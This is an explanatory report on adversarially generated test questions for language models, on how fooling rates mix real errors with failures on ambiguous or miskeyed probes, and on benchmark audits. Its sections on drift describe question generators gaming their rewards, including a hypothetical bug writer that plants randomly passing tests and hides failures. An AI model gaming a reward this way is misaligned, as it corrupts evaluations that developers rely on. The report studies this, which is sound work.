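# Fooling rate and answerability in adversarially generated test questions

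## Questions written to make a model fail, and how they can be defective

Adversarial test generation tests a language model by searching for questions that it gets wrong. A fixed set of test questions becomes less useful as models improve, because strong models come to answer nearly all of them correctly. Researchers therefore have people or other models write new questions aimed at one particular model's weak points, then count how often that model fails. This count is easy to misread because it can include failures recorded on questions that have no determinate answer, or on sound questions whose answers were recorded incorrectly. Neither kind of failure is good evidence of a weakness in the model.

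In this report, a probe is a single test item, made up of a question, any context that comes with it, and a reference answer that a grader compares with the model's reply. The generator is the person, model or search procedure that writes the probe, and the target is the model under test. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. In the passage, Everett meets Mr. Hanson, a town councillor, near a school that closed two years ago. Everett thinks the place would suit a skateboard park if the litter were cleared and the fence mended, and Mr. Hanson asks what Everett and his friends would contribute if the council provided the money. The question is what Everett was trying to persuade Mr. Hanson to do. The reference answer is "provide money for a skateboard park", and the wrong options are to beautify the neighbourhood,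 to build an art centre for children and to cut the area of the parking lot. A target that picks the art centre fails the probe.

The fooling rate is the share of all probes on which the grader marks the target's reply wrong, before anyone has checked the probes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, a system that automates the search for failures, give the underlying definition in symbols. For a target f, a probe x and a reference answer y\*(x),

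fail(x) = 1 if V(f(x), y\*(x)) = 0, and fail(x) = 0 otherwise,

where V is a grader that returns 1 when it accepts the reply as correct. Their "error rate" is the average of fail(x) over all the questions generated, so it is a fooling rate. The grader has two inputs, the reply and the reference answer. Nothing in the formula tests whether x has an answer, or whether y\*(x) is that answer.

### Who or what writes the questions

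Some early adversarial reading tests came from people writing questions against a live model. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had paid crowdworkers read a passage, write a question and highlight its answer in the text. A model then answered the question. If its answer had a word-overlap score above 40% with the highlighted span, the model won and the worker tried again. Otherwise the worker won, and the question went on to further checks. The threshold is lenient so that "New York City" counts as a match for "New York". Workers beat the weakest of three models 59.4% of the time, the middle one 47.1% and the strongest 44.0%. These are fooling rates, since a win required only a mismatch between the model's answer and the worker's. Expert writers also produce defective questions. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) ran a contest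 in which five trivia writers could watch question-answering systems respond as they typed. The contest yielded 399 questions. After cuts by an editor and further cuts based on expert players' comments, 182 remained, though some of the dropped questions may have been sound.

A language model can write the questions instead, at far lower cost. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025), Brown, Balehannina and colleagues give one model a set of questions with the target model's answers, written reasoning and marks. They prompt it to guess at a pattern in the failures and write a new question that tests the guess, then filter the resulting questions for difficulty, correctness and variety. Huang and colleagues add a systematic search. Their program keeps a tree of the probes already tried and repeatedly picks one to vary, based on the share of failures among the variations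 tried so far plus a bonus for branches it has seldom visited. A language model with web search and a Python interpreter writes the new variation, the target answers it, and the program updates the scores along the branch. After a run of failures, the search therefore favours more questions of the same sort. The ability of the writing model also matters. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), models had up to five attempts per topic to produce a question that was not ill-posed and that they could themselves answer correctly. The frontier models always succeeded, while GPT-3.5 did so for 8 topics out of 44.

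The generator can also learn from the target's failures. In reinforcement learning, a program gives each of a model's outputs a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe the usual setup for mathematics in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*. One model, the setter, proposes a problem, and another, the solver, attempts it several times. The setter's reward is the negative of the solver's accuracy, so the hardest problems get the highest reward. They point out that an invalid problem gets the maximum reward, because the solver's accuracy on it is zero. The reference answer in such a system may also come from a model no more reliable than the one under test. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), which describes training a proposer and a solver together, acknowledges that there is no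 inherent reason to trust the proposer's solution over the solver's.

### What a recorded failure can mean

A probe is answerable if the supplied context, or whatever knowledge the test permits, supports a determinate correct answer. It is valid if it is answerable and its reference answer is correct. A probe is either valid or invalid, and the grader marks the target's reply either correct or incorrect, so every probe falls into one of four cells.

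| | Grader marks the reply right | Grader marks the reply wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid probe** | A: the target can do this item | B: genuine error |
| **Invalid probe** | C: a lucky guess, or an assumption that the target shares with the question's writer | D: failure that the defect in the probe may explain |

In these terms, the fooling rate is (B + D) / (A + B + C + D), which counts both genuine errors and failures on defective questions. The validated error rate has the same denominator but counts only the probes that fool the target and that human judges confirm as valid. If the judges make no mistakes, it equals B / (A + B + C + D).

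Two generators can have the same fooling rate even if one exposes far more errors on valid probes. Suppose that each writes 100 probes for the same target. The first produces 90 valid probes, of which the target misses 36, and 10 invalid ones, of which it misses 4. The second produces 60 valid probes, of which the target misses 8, and 40 invalid ones, of which it misses 32. Both have a fooling rate of 40%, but their validated error rates are 36% and 8%. A developer who wanted to repair the target would learn much more from the first generator.

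The size of cell D varies with the care taken over the questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports a check of a factual-recall benchmark that has ten questions for each fact and was not written to defeat a particular model. The researchers reviewed by hand every fact for which four frontier models all failed at least one of the ten questions. There were 237 such facts, 10.7% of the total, and the reviewers removed 43 of them as low quality. That is about 18% of the facts behind unanimous failures, but less than 2% of the whole benchmark. Among 50 further facts on which three of the four models had answered wrongly, the reviewers found 3 errors. Defective questions were rare overall but fairly common among those that every model failed, which are the kind an adversarial generator looks for.

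The same number of defects also weighs more heavily when the target is strong. Human raters gave the questions from *ProbeLLM* an average score of 0.936 for being answerable, which suggests that about 6 in 100 were not. Its fooling rates ran from 31% to 90%, depending on the target and on the benchmark that seeded the search. If the target failed every one of the unanswerable questions, they would account for roughly a fifth of the failures at 31% and only about 7% of them at 90%. (This is a rough upper estimate. It assumes the same share of defects for every target, and it leaves out questions with wrong reference answers.)

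Cell B also includes some grading errors. Sung and colleagues note that "Nikolas II" and "Nikolai II Alexandrovich Romanov" are both acceptable names for the last tsar. A grader that accepts only one of them will mark a correct answer wrong. The question still has a single correct answer, so the remedy is a better grader.

### The defects

Si and colleagues let human annotators mark an item as unanswerable for any of five reasons: missing key information, conflicting information, uninterpretable content, no correct option, or more than one correct option. False premises and wrong reference answers also matter for generators. A question is ill-posed if it has no single correct answer because it is ambiguous, underspecified, contradictory or based on a false premise. A probe is miskeyed if the question is answerable but the reference answer is wrong.

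The simplest defect is missing information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned. The best reply is an abstention, which means declining to answer or explaining that the question cannot be answered as it stands. Kirichenko and colleagues also create this defect on purpose by taking a solvable problem in mathematics or science, deleting everything before the final question, and keeping the original for comparison. A question generator can create the same defect by accident, for instance by writing a question about a passage and leaving out the sentence the answer depends on.

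When a context contains conflicting information, it supports two answers that cannot both be right. If someone added to the skateboard passage that Everett had already raised the money and wanted only the council's permission, the text would support "provide money" in one place and rule it out in another. By contrast, one of the attacks that Si and colleagues tried on this passage adds an irrelevant sentence about a Zimmerman who was trying to dissuade a Mr. Morrison from building an art centre. This sentence may well distract a model, but it concerns other people, so the original answer is still correct.

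A question with a false premise has no correct direct answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the question "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" and accepts replies that either decline to answer or point out the mistaken assumption. If the reference answer were "yes" or "no", a target model that replied that leopards have no wings could be marked wrong for an accurate reply.

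Ambiguity is probably the easiest defect to overlook, since a writer who has one reading in mind may never notice the other. Sung and colleagues illustrate it with "What is a capital of Georgia?" Atlanta is the capital of the American state, and Tbilisi is the capital of the country. If Atlanta is the only reference answer, a target that correctly replies "Tbilisi" is marked wrong, just like one that replies "Paris". Accepting either city, as their reference answer does, would fix the scoring, but the question would still test little more than whether the target knows at least one of the two capitals.

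Editing does not catch every defective question. Sung and colleagues published one about the colour of the sky in Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*, with "orange" as the reference answer. Two thirds of the human answers matched it, against 8.3% of the models' answers, which is the kind of gap an adversarial question is meant to produce. But the painting has several hues, the question does not specify which part of the sky it concerns, and Sung and colleagues themselves class it as ambiguous. Most people can agree on an answer even when the question does not determine one.

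Sometimes a rewrite removes the defect. The answer to "What's the name of Christopher Columbus's most famous ship?" depends on what counts as fame, so Sung and colleagues suggest asking which of his ships supplied the timber for a particular fort in Haiti. In a multiple-choice question, the options can cause the same problem. For the skateboard passage, Si and colleagues had a program extract new wrong options from the text, and one was "repair the fence, it will be a great place for a skateboard park". "Provide money" remains the better choice, but a reader could defend the new option.

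Wording can be uninterpretable to different degrees. Another of the attacks swaps neighbouring letters inside words, so that Everett was "tyring to perusade" Mr. Hanson. Most readers can read that easily. When Si and colleagues applied the swap to every word, the text sometimes became hard for people to read as well, so they limited it to 7.1% of the words. Failures on lightly scrambled text are evidence that a model handles spelling mistakes badly. Past some point, the text is at fault rather than the model, though nobody has located that point exactly.

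Miskeyed probes, which have a wrong reference answer, are harder to spot because the question itself is sound. For example, a probe might ask for an antiderivative of 2x and list x³ as the reference answer. The grader would then mark the correct reply, x², as wrong. Better targets fail such probes more reliably, since a weak target may make the same mistake as the generator.

### Near cases, and what the target may use

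A question can resemble a defective one merely because it is hard. Sung and colleagues compare "Who founded Tbilisi?" with the ambiguous Georgia question and observe that the same proportion of people might answer each correctly, so a low success rate cannot by itself separate difficulty from ambiguity. Checks by human readers can confuse the two as well. Bartolo and colleagues accepted a test question only if at least one of three further readers gave a matching answer, and they acknowledge that this rule will inevitably discard some valid questions.

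Questions that nobody has yet solved need separate treatment. An open conjecture in mathematics may have no ambiguity and no missing premise, but it has no answer that anyone can check. It is therefore not a valid test question now, though it may become one if somebody proves the conjecture. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish unsolved questions from underspecified ones by whether more detail would make them answerable. The dog's weight would make the question about prednisone answerable, but added context would not settle an open conjecture.

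Whether a question is answerable also depends on which sources the target may use. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic test sets, found a passage about Kim Jong-Un paired with a question about the capital of Bolivia and a reference answer about Kim. This item is invalid whether or not the target may use general knowledge. If the target may use only the passage, the question is unanswerable and the target should abstain. If it may also use general knowledge, it can answer from memory, but the reference answer is wrong. The question is also ambiguous, since Sucre is Bolivia's constitutional capital and La Paz is the seat of government. The same study describes an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal paired with a question about the parents of Sigurjón Nordal, whom the article never mentions. The reference answer names Salvör's parents, so a target that correctly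 abstains based on the article will probably be marked wrong.

The skateboard question, by contrast, is easy with the passage, but nobody could answer it without the passage, however well informed, because Everett exists only in the text. Some reading tests, such as SQuAD 2.0, deliberately include questions that cannot be answered from the passage and reward the target for declining, but a generator that scores only wrong answers gives no credit for declining.

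A question can also become defective over time. One question written for Sung and colleagues uses the second letter of BRICS to point to the president of Russia, and its reference answer is Vladimir Putin. If the president changed and nobody updated the reference answer, the probe would be miskeyed, and a target with current information would be marked wrong for a correct answer. If somebody did update it, a target without web access, whose training data ended before the change, would have no permitted source for the new name. Kirichenko and colleagues address this second case by treating a question as unanswerable when its answer has changed since the most recent knowledge cut-off, the date at which a model's training data ends, although a target with a search engine could easily answer the same question.

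Kirichenko and colleagues, and later *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), group unsolved and outdated questions with false premises and missing context. That is reasonable for testing whether a model declines when it should, but it is too coarse for judging a generator, because the defects need different fixes. An ambiguous question needs rewriting, an outdated reference answer needs updating, and a question that the passage cannot answer may need only a change in the rules about what the target may consult.

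## Why maximising a model's errors favours unanswerable questions

A generator can raise its fooling rate by writing valid questions that the target is more likely to get wrong, or by writing more invalid questions. Writing invalid questions is often easier, and simple algebra shows how much it raises the fooling rate.

Let u be the share of probes that are invalid, f_u the target's failure rate on invalid probes, and f_a its failure rate on valid ones. The fooling rate is then

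F = (1 − u) f_a + u f_u.

The term (1 − u) f_a is the share of all probes that expose a genuine error (cell B in the earlier table), and u f_u is the share on which the target fails a defective probe (cell D). Rearranging gives

F = f_a + u (f_u − f_a).

So F rises with u whenever f_u is larger than f_a, and the size of the gap between them sets how fast it rises.

The gap tends to widen as targets improve. A stronger model makes fewer errors on valid questions, which lowers f_a. But it still can't work out the dog's weight, which the prednisone question omits, and, as noted earlier, strong targets are marked wrong on miskeyed questions more reliably than weak ones. The table shows the effect of a falling f_a, assuming that 5% of a generator's probes are invalid and that the target fails 95% of those.

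| Failure rate on valid probes (f_a) | Fooling rate (F) | Invalid probes as a share of all failures | Rise in F for one more point of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42.8% | 11% | 0.55 points |
| 20% | 23.8% | 20% | 0.75 points |
| 10% | 14.3% | 33% | 0.85 points |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% | 0.90 points |
| 1% | 5.7% | 83% | 0.94 points |

The generator is the same in every row. Improving the target alone raises the share of its failures that involve defective questions from about a ninth to more than four fifths.

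It is sometimes easier to work with odds. Among the probes that the target fails, the odds that a given one is invalid are

[u / (1 − u)] × (f_u / f_a).

Halving f_a therefore doubles the odds that any particular failure comes from a bad question.

Meanwhile the validated error rate, which is (1 − u) f_a if the judges make no mistakes, falls as u rises. For the target with f_a = 5%, increasing the generator's share of invalid probes from 5% to 50% raises the fooling rate from 9.5% to 50% but lowers the validated error rate from 4.75% to 2.5%. Someone who looked only at the fooling rate would think the generator had become about five times better at finding weaknesses.

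Treating f_u as a single number is a simplification, because it averages over defects that the target fails at different rates. A target will nearly always fail a question that lacks essential information and has an arbitrary reference answer. On an ambiguous question with two equally natural readings, it might pick the writer's reading half the time. On a four-option question with no correct option, a target that guesses will match the reference answer a quarter of the time, so its failure rate is 75%. A generator optimised to produce errors would tend to favour the defects that the target fails most often, which would increase f_u as well as u.

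### Selecting failures and learning to produce them

Invalid questions can build up among recorded failures even if the generator never changes. Suppose a researcher has a fixed pool of 2,000 questions, 100 of them invalid, and keeps only those that a strong target fails. If f_u is 95% and f_a is 5%, the target fails 95 of the invalid questions and 95 of the 1,900 valid ones. Selection alone has raised the invalid share from 5% in the pool to 50% in the kept set.

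Learned drift is a change in u itself, which happens when training on the target's failures makes the generator write a larger share of invalid probes. In a crude model, the developers train the generator after each round on the probes that fooled the target, and its next batch contains the same proportion of invalid probes as that training set. The odds of an invalid probe then multiply by f_u / f_a every round. If the invalid share starts at 5% and f_a is 40%, the share rises to 11%, 23%, 41% and 63% over four rounds. With the same starting share and f_a at 5%, it reaches 50% after one round and 95% after two.

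Reinforcement learning should start more slowly than this. Suppose a single parameter θ controls how often the generator writes invalid probes, with u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of F with respect to θ is u (1 − u)(f_u − f_a), and training changes θ in proportion to that slope. If f_u − f_a is 0.9, the slope is about 0.04 when u is 5% and about 0.23 when u is 50%. When invalid probes are rare, the generator is seldom rewarded for writing one, so u might rise slowly for a long time and then quickly.

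The kind of tree search Huang and colleagues use falls somewhere between selection and drift. It doesn't retrain the model that writes the questions, but it visits a branch more often if the questions there have a common defect, so the proportion of invalid questions can rise within a single run.

If selection is the only problem, a developer can check the kept questions and discard the bad ones, which takes about the same effort for each batch. With learned drift, however, each new batch contains fewer valid failures than the last. A high defect rate among failures could come from selection alone, so to demonstrate drift a researcher has to judge a random sample of everything the generator writes, both before and after training.

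### Evidence that generators drift

Question generators were exploiting their rewards well before the current generation of language models. In *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, Hosking and Riedel (2019) started with a network that took a document with a marked answer and wrote a question to fit that answer. They then trained it further using automatic rewards. One reward was the word overlap between the marked answer and a separate question-answering model's answer to the new question. Another was a language model's score, which was higher for more predictable wording.

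Training the network on the question-answering reward alone increased that reward, raising the overlap score by 3.9 points. But perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, worsened by 226. One passage named John and Charles Wesley, followed by "anglicans" in brackets, and the network's question about them was "who in anglicans ?" Hosking and Riedel interpret this as pointing to the location of the answer, which was enough for the question-answering model to answer correctly. Training for predictable wording alone produced a question that repeated one phrase in a loop. Combining the two rewards improved both automatic scores, but human raters' average scores on a five-point scale fell from 3.34 to 3.05 for fluency and from 3.12 to 2.75 for relevance.

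This is good evidence that a generator will drift towards whatever its reward does not measure, but it is only indirect evidence about adversarial testing. The reward went up when the question-answering model answered *correctly*, which is the opposite of a fooling-rate reward. The raters scored fluency and relevance but did not judge whether each question had a determinate answer, so the results do not show whether u changed.

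Rewarding errors could well harm answerability more than rewarding correct answers, because almost any garbled question will produce a wrong answer, while a question must keep some link to the passage for another model to answer it correctly.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, make a theoretical argument about a far more capable generator. In their system, one language model plays two roles. As the bug writer, it damages a working codebase and supplies tests that expose the damage. As the solver, it tries to repair the code so that the tests pass. A program first checks that each bug is consistent, for example that the tests pass on the original code and that some of them fail on the damaged version. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the bug writer's reward is

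- −1 if the bug fails the consistency checks,
- −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1,
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

The penalty at s = 0 is there to discourage bugs that nobody can fix. Among the rest, harder bugs earn more.

The solver typically gets eight attempts, so a bug with a true solve rate of p looks impossible with probability (1 − p)^8. The bug writer's expected reward is 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)^8, which is highest when the solver fixes the bug about 26% of the time (Wei and colleagues put it at around 20%).

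The bug writer can guarantee its best possible expected reward by writing a test that passes at random with the probability that maximises that reward, whatever the solver does. It can do this indefinitely, and the solver learns nothing. Wei and colleagues consider some obvious countermeasures and find a way round each. If a test must give the same result every time, the bug writer can derive the "random" number from the text of the submitted code. If the original code has to pass, the test can make an exception for that exact text. If the tests are off limits, the bug writer can hide a random failure in the codebase and scramble the code enough that the solver cannot find the failure. They think this is hard to prevent in theory as long as the bug writer can write arbitrary programs.

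A test that passes at random is an invalid probe, since no repair reliably satisfies it. But the target passes it about a quarter of the time, so a rule against questions that the target *always* fails will not catch it. The rule can also miss ordinary ambiguous questions. Suppose a target is asked for the capital of Georgia and answers "Atlanta" three times out of four and "Tbilisi" otherwise. If the reference answer is "Tbilisi", then s is 0.25 and the question earns close to the maximum.

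Some of the other strategies in the paper use only valid questions. A bug writer or a setter of mathematics problems could settle on one narrow type of question and adjust its difficulty, for instance by asking for the product of longer and longer numbers. Each question has a correct answer, but the solver stops learning anything else.

Wei and colleagues do not report that their model did any of this, and they note that even a very intelligent bug writer might not find the random test if it didn't know how its training worked. Their experiments suggest that the pressure was weak, at least over 150 training steps. When they replaced the reward with one that depended only on the consistency checks, the solver ended up almost as good. They explain that the bug writer can learn little from a single noisy solve rate about what made a bug difficult. Self-play also raised the solver's score by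 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, which would be surprising if most of the bugs had been impossible to fix. The argument is still a reason to expect a sufficiently capable generator to drift towards unanswerable questions under long training, though the experiments give reason to doubt that this happens quickly.

### Invalid questions without any reward for errors

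Drift towards invalid questions can only start if some are generated, and language models generate them even when they aren't asked to fool a model. *Reverse Question Answering* (Balepur, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gave 16 models an answer and asked for a one-sentence question to which it was the only possible answer. The answers came from 3,443 question-and-answer pairs and included plain integers, numbers attached to a fact (such as "127 countries"), and well-known or obscure names. GPT-4o judged whether each question, including its own, had the intended answer, and it agreed with human annotators 90% of the time.

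The models were slightly better at writing questions than at answering them when the answers were names, but much worse when the answers were numbers. For plain integers, two of the model families were over 80 percentage points less accurate at writing questions than at answering them. When asked for a question with the answer 488, GPT-4 wrote "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?", but the correct answer to that question is 77.

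Balepur and colleagues also examined 30 failed questions from each model whose intended answers were numbers attached to facts. For GPT-4, nearly 60% were unanswerable, and the rest had a clear answer that differed from the intended one. Across the models, the most common reasons for failure were missing information and false premises. One GPT-4 question was about how many people attended "the annual community festival last year", but didn't name the festival. One Claude Opus question was about how old Jonathan, the world's oldest tortoise, was when he died in 2022, but Jonathan was still alive. Simply asking for a question with a given answer therefore produced both ill-posed and miskeyed probes, in this report's terms.

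Many of the invalid questions about plain integers combined several steps, such as adding up the legs of a human, a cat and a spider, while the valid ones tended to need one operation or one fact. A separate model rated the invalid questions as harder on average. In adversarial testing, asking for harder questions pushes the writer towards the same multi-step style, so if the pattern holds, u would rise even before any training on the target's errors. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy in writing questions by about 15 percentage points, but this was still well below its accuracy in answering.

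The models then had to answer their own questions without seeing the intended answer, and they were often right. GPT-4 correctly answered 77 to the question about primes. Claude Opus, given the answer "127 countries", had asked how many members of the United Nations lack a veto in the Security Council. It later correctly answered 188. Balepur and colleagues report that Claude Opus wrote an invalid question and then answered it accurately in 33% of cases, and they conclude that ignorance alone does not explain the bad questions.

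The model often answers its own invalid questions accurately, and for miskeyed questions this suggests that f_u is close to 1, because accurate answers are marked wrong. The reference answer to the question about primes is 488, so a target that correctly answered 77 would fail the probe. It would pass only if its own mistake happened to cancel the writer's and produce 488, which Balepur and colleagues found was rare. The accurate answers also suggest a simple check, since a mismatch between the writer's intended answer and its later one is a sign that something is wrong.

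All 16 models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o was already much more consistent than the others on numbers, so current models probably make these mistakes less often. But if the target is strong, even a small u still produces the effect. With f_a at 1% and f_u at 95%, invalid probes make up about half of all failures when u is 1%.

### Audits of questions that models fail

If f_u is larger than f_a, defects should be more common among the questions a model fails than among those it passes. An audit can test this only if it covers both groups. Several well-known benchmarks were audited in 2026. Most of them were not written to defeat one particular model, so the audits provide evidence about selection rather than learned drift.

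SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug or a missing feature and edits the code, and hidden tests are used to check whether the edit is correct. Three experts screened each problem in 2024. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description for at least 82 of these problems (59.4%).

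The hidden tests act as the reference answer. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need, so the answer key was in effect wrong. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so any solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

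OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, which o3 solved reliably, so the audit cannot show that defects are more common among failures than successes. The defect rate for the whole set would be 16.4% if none of the 362 were flawed, and 59.4% if they were flawed as often as the audited problems. Defects are still likely to be more common among failures, because a test that rejects correct solutions tends to make a model fail.

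The figure does show how much defects could matter when the target is strong. The best scores at the time were around 80.9%, or about 95 failures out of 500. If a model failed all 82 flawed problems, they would make up about 86% of its failures. The share is lower for actual models because they pass some of the flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release history. If all 31 tasks were among the 82, then f_u for GPT-5.2 was about 62%. Memorising the benchmark lowers f_u and makes the defects harder to notice.

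OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Researchers working with investigator agents judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate campaign with five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). The filter covered both passed and failed tasks, but people reviewed only the tasks it flagged, and OpenAI doesn't break down the results by whether models had solved the task. The filter also examined traces of failed attempts, which probably made it better at spotting defects in tasks that models fail.

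These figures limit f_u and f_a but don't show which is larger. The best model passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks and failed about 144. If 249 tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 105 of them, so its f_u was at most 58% (or 72% with the lower count of 200). If it passed all 249, then all 144 failures were among the 482 sound tasks, so its f_u was 0 and its f_a was 30%.

Part of the reason is that some defects make a task easier, which inflates scores. The engineers chose low-coverage tests, which let an incomplete fix pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Excluding those tasks leaves roughly 23% to 25% of tasks with defects that could produce false failures. That is close to the top of the range in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post reporting one user's audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of it unsolvable.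 A single user's audit deserves less weight than a reviewed one, but this one did include tasks that models pass.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, had an even higher error rate. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The update of 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The review covered the full benchmark, including problems that models had solved, but the published counts are grouped by difficulty tier and do not separate solved from unsolved problems.

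The update changed or removed 19 of 50 problems in Tier 4 (38%) and 128 of 300 in the lower tiers (43%). Tier 4 is much the hardest part, so one might expect a higher rate there if errors were concentrated in the problems that models fail. These counts give only a rough test, because with only 50 problems in Tier 4, the difference could easily be chance. The tiers also contain different problems by different writers, and the hardest ones may have been checked more carefully.

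Scores before and after the correction are better evidence, because they concern largely the same problems. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on an agency's blog, reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed mostly the same. If that is right, models failed the defective versions of problems more often than the corrected ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes an earlier, confirmed case involving two faulty problems that GPT-5.2 Pro should have received credit for solving.

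The uncorrected errors may also have distorted estimates of how many problems models could solve. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, models had solved 57% of the problems across all available runs, and the estimated ceiling for those models was below 70%. On the corrected set, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the lower tiers and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Much of that increase must come from a better model, but if 42% of the original problems had errors, those errors probably account for some of the apparent ceiling.

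Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions written by experts, admitted questions only if models failed them. If several models must fail a question, and their failures are independent among valid questions and among invalid ones, the odds that the question is invalid are multiplied by f_u / f_a for each model, by the odds formula. With the 5% of invalid submissions and the 40% failure rate used above, the invalid share would be 23% after two models and 41% after three. Real models share many weaknesses, so the true increase would be smaller, and expert review can remove some invalid questions afterwards.

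An audit of the published exam can measure how many questions are defective, but it can't show that selecting questions models failed raised the proportion of defective ones, because the exam excludes the questions models answered correctly. Showing that would require checking a sample of the rejected submissions too. A weaker alternative is to split the published questions by whether newer models answer them correctly and have experts review both groups without knowing which is which.

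The factual-recall check described earlier comes closest to this kind of comparison. Its defect rate rose from 6% among questions that three of the four models failed to 18% among questions that all four failed, but neither group consisted of questions that models generally pass.

### When drift should not occur

The incentive disappears if f_u is no higher than f_a, which can happen when the target is weak or the valid questions are very hard. For example, a target might fail 85% of the valid questions on a four-option test because the wrong options are tempting, but only 75% of the questions with no correct option, where it guesses at random. Each additional percentage point of invalid questions then lowers the fooling rate by 0.1 points. Lenient grading, as with the low-coverage tests in SWE-bench Pro, has a similar effect. So does giving the target credit for saying that an ill-posed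 question has no answer.

Changing the reward can also remove the incentive. If invalid probes earn no reward, the generator's expected reward is (1 − u) f_a, so producing an invalid probe wastes an attempt. The verifier in Lai and colleagues' system is meant to withhold credit in this way. PAIRED, an earlier method for generating training environments, rewards the gap between two agents' results, so a task neither can do earns no reward. A generator may also be unable to change u. For example, a program that fills numbers into a fixed arithmetic template and computes the answers can make its questions longer but cannot leave out a premise.

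Even if f_u is below f_a on average, a generator that can choose among defects may still raise its fooling rate by writing more invalid questions. Suppose the target fails 60% of valid programming tasks. Half of the generator's invalid tasks have lenient tests, which the target fails 10% of the time, and half have overly strict tests, which it fails 95% of the time, for an average of 52.5%. Writing more invalid tasks in the same mixture would lower the fooling rate, but writing more with overly strict tests alone would raise it.

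## Objectives and writing rules that keep questions answerable

A developer who wants hard but valid questions can restrict how the generator writes them or change how it is rewarded. Writing rules mostly prevent wrong reference answers, because each question starts from an answer that someone has already established. Changing the reward is meant to remove the incentive to write bad questions. Most methods of either kind still allow ambiguous questions.

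### Starting from a known answer

In answer-first construction, the generator picks an answer before writing the question. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) describes a typical version for questions about a passage. One model picks a phrase from the passage, a second writes a question that the phrase should answer, and a third tries to answer the question from the passage. The system keeps the question only if the third model returns the original phrase.

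Picking the answer first guarantees that the passage contains it, but the question may still not determine it. Given the skateboard passage and the answer "Mr. Hanson", a generator might write "Who talked about the skateboard park?", which fits Everett just as well. The models Balepur and colleagues tested also started from a given answer and often wrote questions that had a different answer or none.

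Another way to know the answer is to alter a solved problem. Suppose a train covers 120 km in two hours, so its average speed is 60 km/h. A program that changes the distance to 150 km can recompute the speed as 75 km/h. The method is reliable only when the effect of the change can be computed. If a language model adds a half-hour stop to make the problem harder, the reader has to decide whether the average includes the stop, and the old solution doesn't settle that. The bug-writing system of Wei and colleagues applies this method to code by inserting bugs into a program, with the original program as the known solution.

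An alteration can also remove the answer. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) describes taking a question that one passage answers, pairing it with a different passage from the same document, and labelling the new pair unanswerable. The label is probably right, but the second passage might also contain the answer, so a separate model then checks the label.

### Sources and tools that the target lacks

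The question writer can instead use information that the target is not given. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 as the writer. For factual topics, GPT-4 writes questions from Wikipedia articles that support the answers, and the target must answer without the articles. For mathematics, it writes Python code with each question, and the code's output becomes the reference answer. For other languages, it writes the question in English, where models tend to reason better, and a translation system translates it. GPT-4 can therefore write questions that it could not reliably answer unaided.

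The system searches over topics rather than single questions. In each of eight rounds, it gives GPT-4 the target model's accuracy on earlier topics, GPT-4 proposes five new topics, and the system writes 50 questions for each. It then makes the final choice of topic based on the best model's error rate, the spread of scores between models, and how much the models' ranking differs from their ranking on older tests. A run costs about $15.

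The best model's error rate was higher on the generated tests than on tests written by people in history (44.0% versus 10.3%), economics (32.1% versus 5.6%) and mathematics (51.4% versus 38.6%). On multilingual questions, the error rate fell from 60.6% to 11.3% in Li, Kaiyom and colleagues' table, although they write that the improvement holds in every domain.

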